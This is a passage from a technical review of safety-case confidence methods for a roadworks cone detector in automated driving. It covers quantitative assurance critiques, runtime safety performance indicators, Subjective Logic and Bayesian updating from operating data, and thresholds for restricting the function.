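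In six of the techniques, good evidence in one place could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. One of them averages the support for all hazards. Graydon and Holloway gave it an argument with 21 hazards, and support for the top claim came to 0.80. When they supposed that engineers had entered the wrong premises into the proof for one hazard, making the proof worthless, support fell only to 0.77. In another version, operating records showed that a hazard was occurring far more often than allowed, but support was still 0.78. All three arguments are acceptable by the standard that the technique's proposers seem to apply.

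Three techniques were also sensitive to how engineers divide up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway took the version with the worthless proof and merged 19 of the other hazards into one, leaving three. They report that support dropped from 0.77 to 0.08, which would make an acceptable argument unacceptable. But they seem to have divided the total for three hazards by 21. The technique's formula gives about 0.56, with little uncertainty, so the argument might still pass. Even this smaller drop is hard to defend, because only the grouping of the hazards changed.

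One of the Bayesian techniques was barely sensitive to a vital input, the completeness of the hazard list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another technique relied on a questionnaire about the people who wrote the hazard log. Respondents had to say whether there was information on those people's competence, and the answer would be yes even if the information showed a long record of incompetence.

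The same tests are useful for the newer semantics of Herd and colleagues. It does well on the worthless proof if the author treats the hazards as a conjunction, because disbelief of 0.9 in one subclaim makes disbelief in the whole at least 0.9. It does less well when evidence is fused. Suppose the cone detector misses 10 of 20 real cones on a track, and the team fuses this result with the test report. Belief falls only from 0.956 to 0.952, so a large test on images almost completely hides an alarming result with real cones. Belief in the whole also depends on how finely the author divides the hazards. If each hazard has belief of 0.95 and disbelief of 0.05, a conjunction of two has belief of 0.90 and a conjunction of ten has 0.60.

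Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques work, and found two studies. In one, 31 master's students assessed short arguments. When a student assessed the same argument twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on the rating scale, and the calculated results differed from the students' answers by about as much. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same answers to tune the technique. The other study measured safety experts' expectations of a technique rather than its accuracy. After a presentation, 13 of 21 experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, and 8 were neutral.

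Most of the proposals also don't explain how to use the resulting confidence figure to make a decision. If a technique gives 80% confidence, the reader doesn't know whether that is far too little, barely enough or plenty.

### What proponents reply

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that several of the counterexamples are serious, and argue that their own method avoids them because assessors calculate confidence only after the argument has passed review. Assessors first look for defeaters and check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the subclaims are true and establish the parent claim. They would reject an argument with a worthless proof at this stage, so they would never calculate its average.

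This works well for extreme cases but not for moderate ones. Suppose the reviewers accept 20 equally important claims as true, with 95% confidence in 19 of them and 60% in the last. The average is 93%, which hides the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to reveal such claims, but someone has to look at the individual confidences to find them. A report to a decision maker should therefore include the lowest confidences as well as the confidence in the top-level claim.

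They consider the example about dividing hazards contrived, because a sensible argument divides naturally and confidence in smaller pieces would change accordingly. If a team splits one test campaign into ten, each part provides less evidence. This reasoning holds for tests, but may not hold for a proof that covers ten hazards equally well. Their own weights are a better defence, because if each hazard's weight is proportional to its share of the risk, splitting a hazard also splits its weight and the average stays the same. The assessors then have to estimate those shares.

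For the incomplete hazard list, their method multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the conditions the step depends on. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, confidence in safety would be 89.9% if the list is almost certainly complete and 0.09% if it almost certainly isn't. These results are much more plausible than a range from 86% to 90%.

Avoiding known counterexamples does not show that a method gives trustworthy results. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with reasoning and worked examples, as do Herd and colleagues. Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests: whether different people get similar results for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. The last would be the most convincing, but it is hard to carry out because accidents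 are rare and safety cases are usually confidential.

### Use in practice

Practitioners have made little use of these calculations so far. The main concern is the extra effort combined with too little guidance on how to create and interpret quantitative assessments, according to Herd and colleagues, who cite a study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2025).

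Herd and colleagues' own example shows how much effort this takes, since an argument with three items of evidence needs 17 judgements. Its six support steps need twelve conditional opinions, and the assumption needs another for the case in which it is false. The other four are opinions on the assumption itself and on each item of evidence. Where there are no data, experts can give these judgements in calibrated verbal categories, but someone has to justify how each category is converted to a number.

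A team can get some of the benefit with much less work by using rough figures only to compare options. Suppose the cone detector's developers have 90% confidence in each of G2, G4 and G6, 70% in G3 because they are unsure how well the images represent real roadworks, and 93% in G5. If the claims are independent, the product is 0.47. More test images of the same kind might raise G5 to 99% and the product to 0.51. A survey of construction sites, followed by images of whatever was missing, might raise G3 to 90% and the product to 0.61. Nobody should approve or reject the function because of the 0.47, but the survey would still raise the product more than the extra test images would, even if all five estimates were off by several points.

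## Choosing what to monitor in operation

Reviewers approve a safety case after examining specific software, specific cars and a description of specific roads, so their approval depends on predictions about operation. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) points out that these predictions can be wrong from the start without anyone noticing until the system is in use, or can be right at release and become wrong later.

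### How a sound case becomes unsound

The table gives invented examples of changes that would each undermine the cone detector's argument.

| Change | Example | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the inputs | After a wet winter, most cones are dirtier than those in the test images | The step from the test set to the road (ACP-I) |
| Broken assumption | A road authority switches to yellow cones | The description of the operating domain (ACP-C) |
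| New triggering condition | Crews fit flashing lamps to the cones, and the glare hides the white bands | The claim that the team found every cause of failure that matters (ACP-I) |
| Change to the surrounding system | Workshops fit a windscreen with a darker tint | The use of test images taken through the old glass (ACP-S) |

One change can affect many claims, which *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls a "ripple effect". The new windscreen might also shift the camera's calibration and shorten the distance at which the detector first finds a cone, which would invalidate the braking calculation. The paper observes that standards require revision of the safety case but offer little advice on how to revise it.

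Other changes are deliberate and look harmless. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) discuss *practical drift*, in which people gradually reduce a system's safety margins to improve its performance. Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. To get more aircraft through a runway, the operator might allow larger deviations from the centreline. If no aircraft leaves the runway, the looser limit seems safe, even though the risk has risen.

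Suppose the cone detector's manufacturer raises the function's speed limit from 90 to 100 km/h because customers complain. With the braking and delay assumed earlier, the car needs about 119 m to stop at the new limit, but the contract only guarantees detection of cones within 100 m. The car seldom has to stop for the first cone it detects, so the problem might not show up in accident figures for years.

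### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed connecting the safety case to operation so that people can manage safety proactively throughout a system's life. Habli, in the slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes a cycle of four steps:

1. **Identify** the assurance deficits and link them to observable quantities, called assurance variables.
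2. **Monitor** those quantities in operation.
3. **Analyse** the data, compare them with thresholds and update confidence in the claims.
4. **Respond** by changing the system, its environment or the safety case.

Some of this can be automatic. One of Habli's example rules removes the part of an argument that depends on an assumption, such as a limit on traffic density, when the assumption stops being true. Another creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold. The first rule could be dangerous on its own, because the top claim might lose its support while the function stayed switched on in every car.

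Habli notes that, according to almost all theories of safety, accidents are rarely total surprises. The relevant information usually existed, but it was hard to find or analyse, or people gave it low priority. A team that monitors everything could easily recreate this problem, so it matters a great deal which deficits the team chooses to monitor. Habli does not say how to choose them.

### Safety performance indicators

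UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses *safety performance indicators* (SPIs) to make operating data a formal part of the safety case. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that an SPI is a metric with a threshold, supported by evidence and linked to a claim. According to *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), SPIs help check that assumptions are valid, that measures against risk work as well as expected, and that the system responds to faults as intended.

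An ordinary key performance indicator needs no such link to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) warns that people tend to call other measures SPIs too, such as ride quality. The share of drivers who switch on Construction Zone Assist may be useful to the sales department, but it is not an SPI because no claim in the cone detector's outline depends on it.

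A *lagging* indicator counts events such as collisions after they happen, while a *leading* indicator is meant to warn of them beforehand, for instance by counting the pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not acceptable. The standard also highly recommends estimating the remaining risk from leading indicators and correcting them against lagging results. Without that comparison, a team might spend months reducing single-frame misses that the tracker was already handling well.

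Denney and Pai's indicators include an exposure as well as a metric and a threshold. If the target is at most one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations, the indicator has a threshold of one event and an exposure of a million operations. They derive a separate indicator for low-visibility taxiing on a wet runway at dusk, which they assume makes up 10% of operations, by keeping the threshold at one event and reducing the exposure to 100,000. But this allows ten times the target rate in that context, which uses up the whole allowance for a million operations. If indicators for other contexts are derived in the same way, each context can stay within its limit while the total exceeds the target.

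Denney and Pai also attach indicators to a model of how hazards develop and which safeguards stop them. The model helps to estimate how much the risk has changed, whereas a violated claim shows where an argument has failed. For the cone detector, the model could help to show whether the map and tracker are compensating for a rise in missed cones or whether cars are entering the closed lane as a result.

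*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still scarce, and looks for SPIs for robots that work alongside people. Such a robot's speed and force limits are comparatively easy to monitor because sensors can measure both directly. *A Discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA)* (2023) uses an argument built around doubts to identify indicators for a system already in use, the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. However, that system's task is very different from recognising objects in images.

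### Deriving monitors from the argument

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy criticise the habit of monitoring whatever data happen to be available, or of relying only on engineering judgement. In their approach, the team asks what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each element of the safety argument. These possible defeaters are like those that safety case authors look for at design time, except that the counter-evidence does not exist yet. The team then specifies what to monitor, how to judge it and what should trigger an assessment.

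They demonstrate the method on the object detector of an autonomous vehicle and list nine monitors, including these five.

| What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians across the fleet | The rate per 1,000 miles is 10% above the rate in the test results |
| Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | The images fall outside the test distribution |
| Changes to sensors or processors | Someone reports a modification |
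| Camera maintenance records | The last calibration was more than six months ago |
| Version of the detection software | A car runs a version that nobody has approved |

Several of these monitors need no new sensor, only people who keep records and check them.

The 10% margin for missed pedestrians works in their example because the detector comfortably exceeded its requirement in tests. Crossing the trigger therefore starts an assessment while the detector still meets that requirement. Ratiu and colleagues read UL 4600 more strictly and take a violated SPI to mean that the claim is false. On either reading, the claim can be false even if the indicator stays within its threshold.

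The cone detector has less room for an early warning. It missed 4.34% of the cones in its test, so a 10% margin puts the trigger at 4.78%, just below the contract's illustrative limit of 5%. If the developer checks 500 independent cones each month, an unchanged detector will exceed the trigger by chance about one month in three. With 9,000 cones, this would happen in about one check in fifty. Under a strict reading, the team would then have to declare a true claim false, so it has to choose the sample size and threshold together.

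The unit used to measure the miss rate also matters. Misses per 1,000 miles will rise if the cars start driving where there are more pedestrians, even if the detector is as good as before. Misses per pedestrian or per cone avoid this problem, but require finding out how many pedestrians or cones the cars encountered.

Reviewing the argument reveals only the doubts that someone can foresee. In *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem (2022) also want a system to detect when it is exposed to a hazardous condition nobody knew about, react immediately and start a redesign. According to Herd and Heinemann's summary, the paper's framework sorts monitors by the uncertainty they address: known conditions and known gaps in knowledge, unknown unknowns, or the assertions at ACPs.

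For the cone detector, a visibility sensor would monitor a known condition, because the team knows that fog matters but not when a car will meet it. A check for unfamiliar images is meant to catch unknown unknowns. An ACP monitor checks the safety case itself and may have no immediate use to the car. For example, if a survey finds yellow cones in one region, the developer learns that ACP-C is wrong there, even if no car has yet driven past them.

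### Three monitors for the cone detector

Here is one possible monitor for each ACP, with invented figures.

| Assertion | What would count against it | Monitor and threshold | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP-C: The operating domain fits the roadworks where drivers use the function | Crews use cones that the description excludes | People view photographs of 100 randomly chosen sites each month; one site with such cones crosses the threshold | The engineer responsible for the operating domain |
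| ACP-S: The test report is good evidence of how the detector performs on images like those in the test | The detector does worse on new images of the same kind | People label images containing 9,000 cones each quarter, in conditions that the test covered; the threshold is 4.78% missed | The test team |
| ACP-I: G2 to G6 are enough to establish G1 | The detector fails for a reason that the argument does not address | Analysts look for the cause of every miss in labelled images from all conditions; three neighbouring cones missed without a known cause cross the threshold | The safety analysts |

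If 3% of sites use unusual cones, a monthly sample of 100 sites has a 95% chance of including at least one. The developer should choose the sites from road authorities' records, because the detector's own reports would leave out the sites where it failed to recognise the cones at all.

Limiting the monitor at ACP-S to tested conditions helps the team tell whether the test or the inference from it was wrong. Suppose the detector misses 7% of cones on dry roads in daylight, which the test covered well. If the camera and software are unchanged, the test was probably misleading, perhaps because of errors in its labels. If the detector misses only 4% there but 12% of cones with flashing lamps, the test result was sound, but the inference from the test to the road has failed. UL 4600 also requires the team to associate SPI data with the configuration that produced them, so that an old version's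 misses do not count against a new one.

At ACP-I, the threshold is three neighbouring cones because the developer may have accepted a few scattered misses without a known cause before release.

### Handing responsibilities to the operator

The people who have to respond may work for different organisations. For an autonomous vehicle, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy mention fleet owners, independent service centres, manufacturers and individual owners, and add that national requirements may differ. The cone detector's argument assumes a calibrated camera, but an independent workshop may do the calibration.

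Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, propose marking such dependencies with an *operational claim point* (OCP), drawn like an ACP. Each OCP leads to a separate argument about operation. Operators can then concentrate on what they have to do without reading all the design details, and designers have to state what they expect instead of referring vaguely to standard procedures.

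The insulin pump example has an OCP on the definition of "routine use". In hospitals, the argument relies on procedures and audits. For patients at home, it relies on training and follow-up, every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every twelve months for established ones. The list of hazards has an ACP for its completeness at design time and an OCP for finding new hazards that arise in use.

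The cone detector could have an OCP on the assumption about the camera, supported by a service schedule, a second person's check of each calibration and a regular review of the records. Fenn and colleagues use a similar argument for an aircraft's emergency chutes. Such records show that people did the work, but a camera can move the day after its service. Measuring camera drift automatically, which is also on Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's list, would strengthen the argument.

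Fenn and colleagues still plan to evaluate OCPs with designers and operators. They also see a need to check whether several operational measures could fail for the same reason. If one overworked workshop calibrates the camera, checks the calibration and reviews the records, the three measures provide much less protection than they appear to in the diagram.

### Counting misses without the right answers

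Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose counting missed pedestrians across a fleet but don't explain how to do it. No simulator supplies the true positions on a motorway, and a missed cone leaves no trace in the detector's output. The developer therefore has to use substitutes, each of which misses something.

**Disagreement between sensors.** If the car also has a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, the developer can count how many of the cones found by the lidar the camera missed. This works continuously and without human labour, but cones that are hard for one sensor are often hard for the other. Suppose there are 1,000 cones, of which 100 are half hidden, and the sensors find these shares:

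| | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cones in plain view | 98% | 95% |
| 100 half-hidden cones | 70% | 40% |

The camera actually misses 18 + 30 = 48 cones, or 4.8%. The lidar finds 855 + 40 = 895 cones. If the sensors fail independently within each group, the camera misses about 17 + 12 = 29 of the cones the lidar finds, or 3.3%. The comparison understates the camera's miss rate because it leaves out most of the half-hidden cones. The lidar may also mistake a marker post for a cone, which would wrongly count as a camera miss.

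The developer can also compare frames from the same camera. A cone that the detector first finds at 40 m was almost certainly already there when the car was 100 m away, so the recording shows how late the detection was. But this method can't identify cones that the detector never found.

People can later label a random sample of recordings. This gives a much less biased count if they look at whole images without seeing the detector's boxes, but the results arrive weeks later, and the labellers may overlook the same faint cones as before. If the cars upload only scenes in which the detector reported cones, the labellers will never see a site where it missed the entire row. Even with random selection, rare failures take a long time to appear. If the detector misses a whole row at one site in 10,000, labelling 500 sites a month will reveal one such failure every 20 months on average.

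When a map lists roadworks and the detector reports no cones, either the detector has missed the whole row or the map is out of date. A map can therefore reveal the most dangerous misses quickly, but it usually can't show whether the detector found 19 cones out of 20 or all of them. It also provides no check at emergency roadworks that nobody has added to the map yet.

**Human reports.** Drivers and road workers can report failures that no one thought to monitor, such as when a car recognised every cone and still steered the wrong way. They rarely notice a missed detection that had no consequences. If drivers report one late reaction in fifty, ten reports represent about 500 events, but the developer won't know the reporting rate and so can't estimate the total. The number of reports may also fall because drivers have got used to the problem.

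The labelled sample can help correct the cheaper measures. In the lidar example, the comparison gave a miss rate of 3.3% when the actual rate was 4.8%. If the comparison later gives 4%, the actual rate is probably nearly 6%, provided that the mix of visible and half-hidden cones has stayed about the same. Because that mix can change, the developer needs to keep labelling new samples and updating the correction.

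### Arguing for the monitors

A developer who relies on monitors has to show that the monitors are good enough. Ratiu and colleagues set out an argument for this. Its top claim is that the SPIs, as part of the organisation's safety management, keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it: the team has defined sufficient SPIs, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds adequately.

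The claim about definitions is the hardest to support. Lagging SPIs must capture every system-level incident, loss and near miss. Leading SPIs must give people enough warning to react, and the SPIs must cover all important parts of the safety case. But a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. For example, the three monitors proposed for the cone detector would not directly check whether the tracker still limits the effects of missed cones (claim G4).

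Ratiu and colleagues find eleven defeaters in their own argument, including the possibility that no set of SPIs is sufficient in an open and changing world. They propose eight *meta-SPIs*, which monitor how well the SPIs themselves work. One detects losses that occur even though no SPI on a lower-level claim is violated. Another detects when an SPI is violated again before analysts have dealt with its earlier violations, and a third detects violations whose cause nobody can find.

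If a car enters a closed lane and none of the cone detector's monitors gave a warning, the developer should question the monitors as well as the detector. Another of the meta-SPIs can reveal gaps in the monitoring before an accident does, by comparing SPIs at different levels of the argument. Suppose the developer also counts the sites that the car recognises too late. If that count crosses its threshold while the miss rate for cones stays within its own, the lower-level monitors are missing a problem. The comparison fails if both counts rely on the lidar to reveal what the camera missed, because a row of cones that neither sensor detects would appear in neither count.

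Ratiu and colleagues have yet to validate this early proposal, but the meta-SPI for a backlog is easy to apply to the cone detector. At the miss rate from the test, a quarterly sample of 9,000 cones contains about 390 misses. If finding the cause of each takes an hour, one analyst working 40 hours a week needs almost ten of the quarter's thirteen weeks. If the miss rate rises by half, the analysis takes more than fourteen weeks, so the backlog grows when the developer most needs to know why the detector is failing.

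## Updating confidence from operating data and acting on it

Someone has to decide how much the counts from the cone detector's monitors should change confidence in the safety case, and how low confidence may fall before the manufacturer restricts the function. For the first decision, Herd and Heinemann propose a rule that raises confidence gradually while nothing goes wrong and cuts it immediately when a problem occurs.

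### From a window of frames to a new opinion

The rule uses a safety performance indicator (SPI) attached to one claim about the detector's performance. The monitor counts a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor computes an opinion on whether the indicator holds, using the same formulas that turn hits and misses in a test into an opinion. With eight good frames and two violations, belief is 8/12, disbelief is 2/12 and uncertainty is 2/12.

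Two operations then update the opinion on the claim:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Here ω is the old opinion on the claim, ω′ is the new one, and ω_SPI is the opinion on the indicator. The operator ⊕ is fusion, which adds the window's evidence to the evidence already collected. The operator ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so ¬ω_SPI is the opinion that the indicator is violated. The operator ⊠ is the *refuting challenger*, which moves belief in the claim to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

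The refuting challenger comes from work on defeaters by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. Herd and Heinemann use it because they regard a violation as specific evidence against the claim, and not just as a reason to be less sure. They describe the penalty as proportional to the belief that the indicator is violated. The calculations below assume the simplest version, in which the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief *d*_SPI in the indicator:

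*b*′ = *b*(1 − *d*_SPI)

*d*′ = *d* + *b* × *d*_SPI

*u*′ = *u*

With a different formula for the penalty, the numbers would change.

### What happened in the simulator

Herd and Heinemann tried the rule on their cone detector in the simulator. They started from the test opinion with its added uncertainty and updated it after every window.

As violations accumulated in one scenario, uncertainty about the claim turned into disbelief. Belief in the claim started high but uncertain and ended lower but more certain. In a second scenario there were no violations, so belief rose as uncertainty shrank. Some uncertainty remained after the third scenario, the short night segment. In a scene with misdetected cones, belief in the claim dropped together with belief in the indicator and then recovered slowly.

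The rule therefore behaved as intended in these scenarios, but Herd and Heinemann did not compare it with an ordinary statistical update or check whether a drop in belief gave useful warning of a car entering the closed lane.

### A worked example

Suppose the team moves a fifth of the test report's belief and disbelief to uncertainty. The resulting opinion is equivalent to only 8 observations, down from 2,440. The table shows how one window of ten frames then changes that opinion.

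| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report after the discount | 0.765 | 0.035 | 0.200 |
| After a window without violations | 0.883 | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| After a window with two violations, fusion only | 0.783 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| After the same window, with the penalty | 0.652 | 0.248 | 0.100 |

Fusion alone raises belief from 0.765 to 0.783, even though the detector lost at least half the cones in two of the ten frames, because the eight good frames turn more uncertainty into belief than the two bad frames take away. The penalty is meant to prevent this increase. It moves a sixth of the 0.783 to disbelief, so the window as a whole lowers belief.

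### Where the rule goes wrong

Under the assumed penalty, a window that contains violations can still raise belief in the claim, although Herd and Heinemann state that violations cannot increase it. If the team had discounted the test report by half, the opinion would start at (0.478, 0.022, 0.500). A ten-frame window with one violation would then raise belief to about 0.71, and one with two violations would raise it to 0.59. Three violations would leave it near 0.478. The less the team knows at the start, the more violations a window can contain before belief falls.

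The result also depends on how violations are distributed across windows. Suppose we start from the opinion in the worked example, and the car then records 20 frames, two of them with violations.

| How the rule receives the 20 frames | Final belief |
|---|---|
| Two windows, both violations in the second | 0.71 |
| Two windows, one violation in each | 0.74 |
| Two windows, both violations in the first | 0.77 |
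| One window of 20 frames | 0.78 |
| Fusion without a penalty | 0.86 |

One reason to give recent violations more weight is that they may be the first sign of a change on the road. But if a thousand cars send in their windows overnight, the order in which they arrive may depend on each car's mobile connection. The team should sort the windows by recording time before updating and keep their length fixed, or two analysts could get different results from the same recordings.

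A low but steady rate of violations causes a more serious problem. Suppose one frame in every window is a violation. Each window adds nine good frames, and the penalty then cancels a twelfth of all the favourable evidence so far. Favourable evidence therefore levels off at 99 frames, where the penalty cancels as much as the window adds, because (99 + 9)/12 = 9. The total amount of evidence keeps growing, so belief falls towards zero. After 100 windows it is about 0.10, although nine frames in ten were good.

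Rarer violations only delay the fall in belief. With one violation in every 100 frames, belief drops to about 0.11 after 10,000 frames, or just over eight minutes at 20 frames per second. This would happen even if the vehicle's engineers had allowed for that rate of violations. They could prevent it by gradually discounting old evidence. If they never kept more than 100 frames' worth, belief would settle at about 0.46 with one violation per 100 frames.

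How fast belief recovers depends on the discount, which the team chose by hand. In the worked example, one clean window after the bad one brings belief back above its starting value. Without a discount, a clean window raises belief by only 0.0002, because the 2,440 cones from the test far outweigh it. Even with those cones, a window with two violations cuts belief from 0.956 to 0.796, and belief then takes almost 900 clean windows to recover.

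### What the indicator measures

The rule also depends on the indicator matching the claim. The illustrative contract allows the detector to miss 5% of the cones, but a frame counts as a violation only when the detector misses 50% of them. A detector that missed four out of ten cones in every frame would therefore never violate the indicator. After 100 windows, belief in the claim would be 0.998, although recall was only 60%.

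The opposite can happen when few cones are in view. If the detector misses 5% of cones independently and each frame contains one cone, 40% of windows have a violation. With ten cones in each frame, about 1 window in 1,600 has one. The team's confidence in the same detector therefore falls at the end of a site where cones are sparse and recovers in the middle.

The published procedure counts a frame with no cones in range as a success. In the worked example, ten seconds of empty road (200 frames) would raise belief from 0.765 to 0.989 without testing whether the detector can find a cone. The team can easily correct this by skipping such frames. It should also derive its threshold from the contract, for instance by comparing the share of cones missed at a whole site with the 5% limit.

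Herd and Heinemann assume that windows are independent, and plan to relax this. At 90 km/h, a car takes four seconds, or eight windows, to reach a cone 100 m away, so one badly placed cone can count against the detector eight times. Counting one result per site would be slower, but the results would be much closer to independent.

### Bayesian updating of the risk

Denney and Pai use ordinary Bayesian statistics instead. They start with a probability distribution based on tests, update it with counts from operation, and use the result in a model of how hazards develop to get a new estimate of the risk of an accident.

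The example is again the aircraft that taxis by itself. One of its safeguards, perception failover, is supposed to stop using the neural network's position estimate when the estimate can no longer be trusted. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, which gives a Beta(24, 8) distribution with a mean of 0.75. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. In the next ten taxi operations, the safeguard fails four times, judged by the original standard. Adding the six successes and four failures gives Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714.

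They also update the probability that the runway markings are obscured, because the safeguard could only have failed on those four occasions if it was needed.

| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failover works when needed | 0.75 | 0.714 |
| Markings are obscured | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Aircraft leaves the side of the runway | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ |

The value in the last row has risen by a factor of 1.49, but the risk stays in the same category on the aviation authorities' matrix. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 15 times the original value, and the aircraft no longer meets its safety target. The calculation can show this even if no one has seen an aircraft leave the runway. Denney and Pai suggest tracking the ratio over time, so that a steady rise reveals drift even while the risk category stays the same.

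The example is only meant to illustrate the method, but its details matter to anyone who copies it. Denney and Pai count the six other operations as successes when they update the safeguard, which implies that the aircraft needed the safeguard each time. But they count the same six as operations with visible markings when they update the markings. If the aircraft needed the safeguard only four times, the safeguard failed every time, and its mean falls to 24/36, or 0.67. If the aircraft needed it in all ten operations, the markings were obscured more often than the table shows. In either case, the risk rises by more than a factor of 1.49.

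Pooling the counts is also questionable once the operator has changed the safeguard. The 32 tests were run under the old setting, and the safeguard worked only six times in ten under the new one, so the average of 0.714 describes neither setting. But ten operations are too few to prove a change, because a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten. The indicator for this safeguard allows at most two failures in ten, and a safeguard with the same 75% success rate would exceed that limit almost half the time.

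Denney and Pai acknowledge several limits. The simple model of independent trials may be reasonable only at first, so a team has to recheck the model's conditions as data accumulate. Their prototype passes on only the mean of each distribution, which hides how uncertain the final risk is. Estimating the probability of very rare events this way is also open to legitimate doubt, which is one reason they emphasise the relative change in risk.

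### The case for a prompt penalty

A Bayesian update responds to violations even without the penalty. In the worked example, the expected value before the window is 0.765 + 0.5 × 0.200 = 0.865. After two violations in ten frames, fusion alone lowers it to 0.833, even though belief rises. So part of the problem the penalty is meant to solve comes from looking only at belief instead of the expected value.

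The stronger reason for a penalty is that a long good record can mask a sudden failure. Suppose the detector, after achieving the full test result, misses every cone for ten frames in a row. Ordinary counting lowers belief from 0.956 to 0.952, while the assumed penalty lowers it to 0.16. If road crews have just started using a new kind of cone, the old record has little bearing on those ten frames, and a prompt warning could prevent an accident.

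The drawback of this speed is that after a penalty, 0.16 is neither the detector's hit rate nor the probability that it meets its requirement, so nobody should use it to calculate risk. A team could get the same warning from an alarm that goes off after ten bad frames, without changing the statistical estimate. Herd and Heinemann consider the two approaches complementary, since theirs shows which claim is in doubt and the Bayesian one shows how that affects the risk. For the cone detector, it seems sensible to keep an ordinary estimate for each known condition and a separate alarm for sudden clusters of misses.

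### Setting thresholds for action

A confidence figure needs a threshold if it is to lead to action. When the figure is the probability that the safety argument is correct, the team can derive the threshold from the tolerable risk. In the earlier illustration, the car entered a closed lane at 1 site in 10,000 if the argument was correct and at 1 in 100 if it was wrong. If the manufacturer can tolerate 1 in 1,000, it needs a confidence *P* for which

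0.0001 × *P* + 0.01 × (1 − *P*) ≤ 0.001

This gives *P* ≥ 0.91, so the manufacturer should restrict the function if confidence falls below 91%. The team can't derive a threshold this way for a penalised belief, so it has to find one by replaying recorded drives and checking which values would have given a useful warning.

It is best to choose thresholds before the results arrive, when nobody yet has a reason to move them. In the confidence method from *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026), the team sets the criteria for deployment before it assesses the evidence. After deciding to deploy, it sets criteria for operation, monitors belief, and decides how to respond.

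Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that the manufacturer doesn't switch the function on and off repeatedly. If, for example, 10% of a healthy detector's windows contain a violation and the windows are independent, about 1 in 1,000 runs of three windows will have a violation in every window. At two windows per second, a rule that acts after three such windows in a row would trigger about seven times an hour. Three windows also take 1.5 seconds, during which the car travels 37.5 m. Waiting for a longer run may suit a decision about the whole fleet, but a car that may be about to enter a closed lane has to react to the first strong warning.

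### What to do when confidence changes

Two opinions with the same expected value can require different responses. For example, (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) and (0.45, 0.05, 0.50) both have an expected value of 0.70. The first includes real evidence against the claim, so the manufacturer should restrict the function and look for the cause. In the second, the main problem is a lack of evidence, so the manufacturer should collect more data before letting drivers rely on the claim.

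Here are some possible responses for the cone detector.

| Finding | First response | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Crews in one region use yellow cones | Switch the function off in that region | A new version passes tests with yellow cones |
| Cars enter closed lanes and nobody knows why | Withdraw the function everywhere | Analysts find the cause and reviewers accept a revised safety case |
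| The detector misses more distant cones than before | Lower the speed limit and label new images | The miss rate is back within the contract |
| There is little evidence from dusk | Limit use to daylight and collect images at dusk | The dusk images support the same claims as the daylight images |
| The record is good and the causes of most misses are known | Collect evidence for a wider operating domain | Reviewers accept a safety case for the wider domain |

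Diemert notes that the response to an invalid claim might be as simple as stopping operation. If users need the system to stay available, the developer may have to let it adapt while running or return to the design.

One kind of adaptation Diemert describes uses *conditional safety certificates*, or ConSerts, which list each component's demands on other components and what it guarantees if those demands are met. During operation, the system checks whether the demands and guarantees still match. For example, the cone detector could guarantee detection at 100 m with a clean camera but only at 50 m with a dirty one. With the braking and delay assumed in the contract, a car needs about 48 m to stop from 60 km/h, so it could continue at that speed until someone cleaned the lens, provided the team had already tested the detector with dirty lenses.

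Even with good measurements, someone has to weigh safety against performance. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes software that calculates confidence in chosen properties while a system is running. Its developers still used engineering judgement to balance lower risk against performance when choosing how the system should respond.

Herd and Heinemann expect fleet operators, engineers and regulators to use the updated opinions differently. Fleet operators can exclude troublesome scenarios or add human supervision, and engineers can decide which images to collect and label. Regulators may prefer periodic summaries that show how the manufacturer handled each violation, so the manufacturer has to record its reasons for not acting as well as for acting.

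### The inner and outer loops

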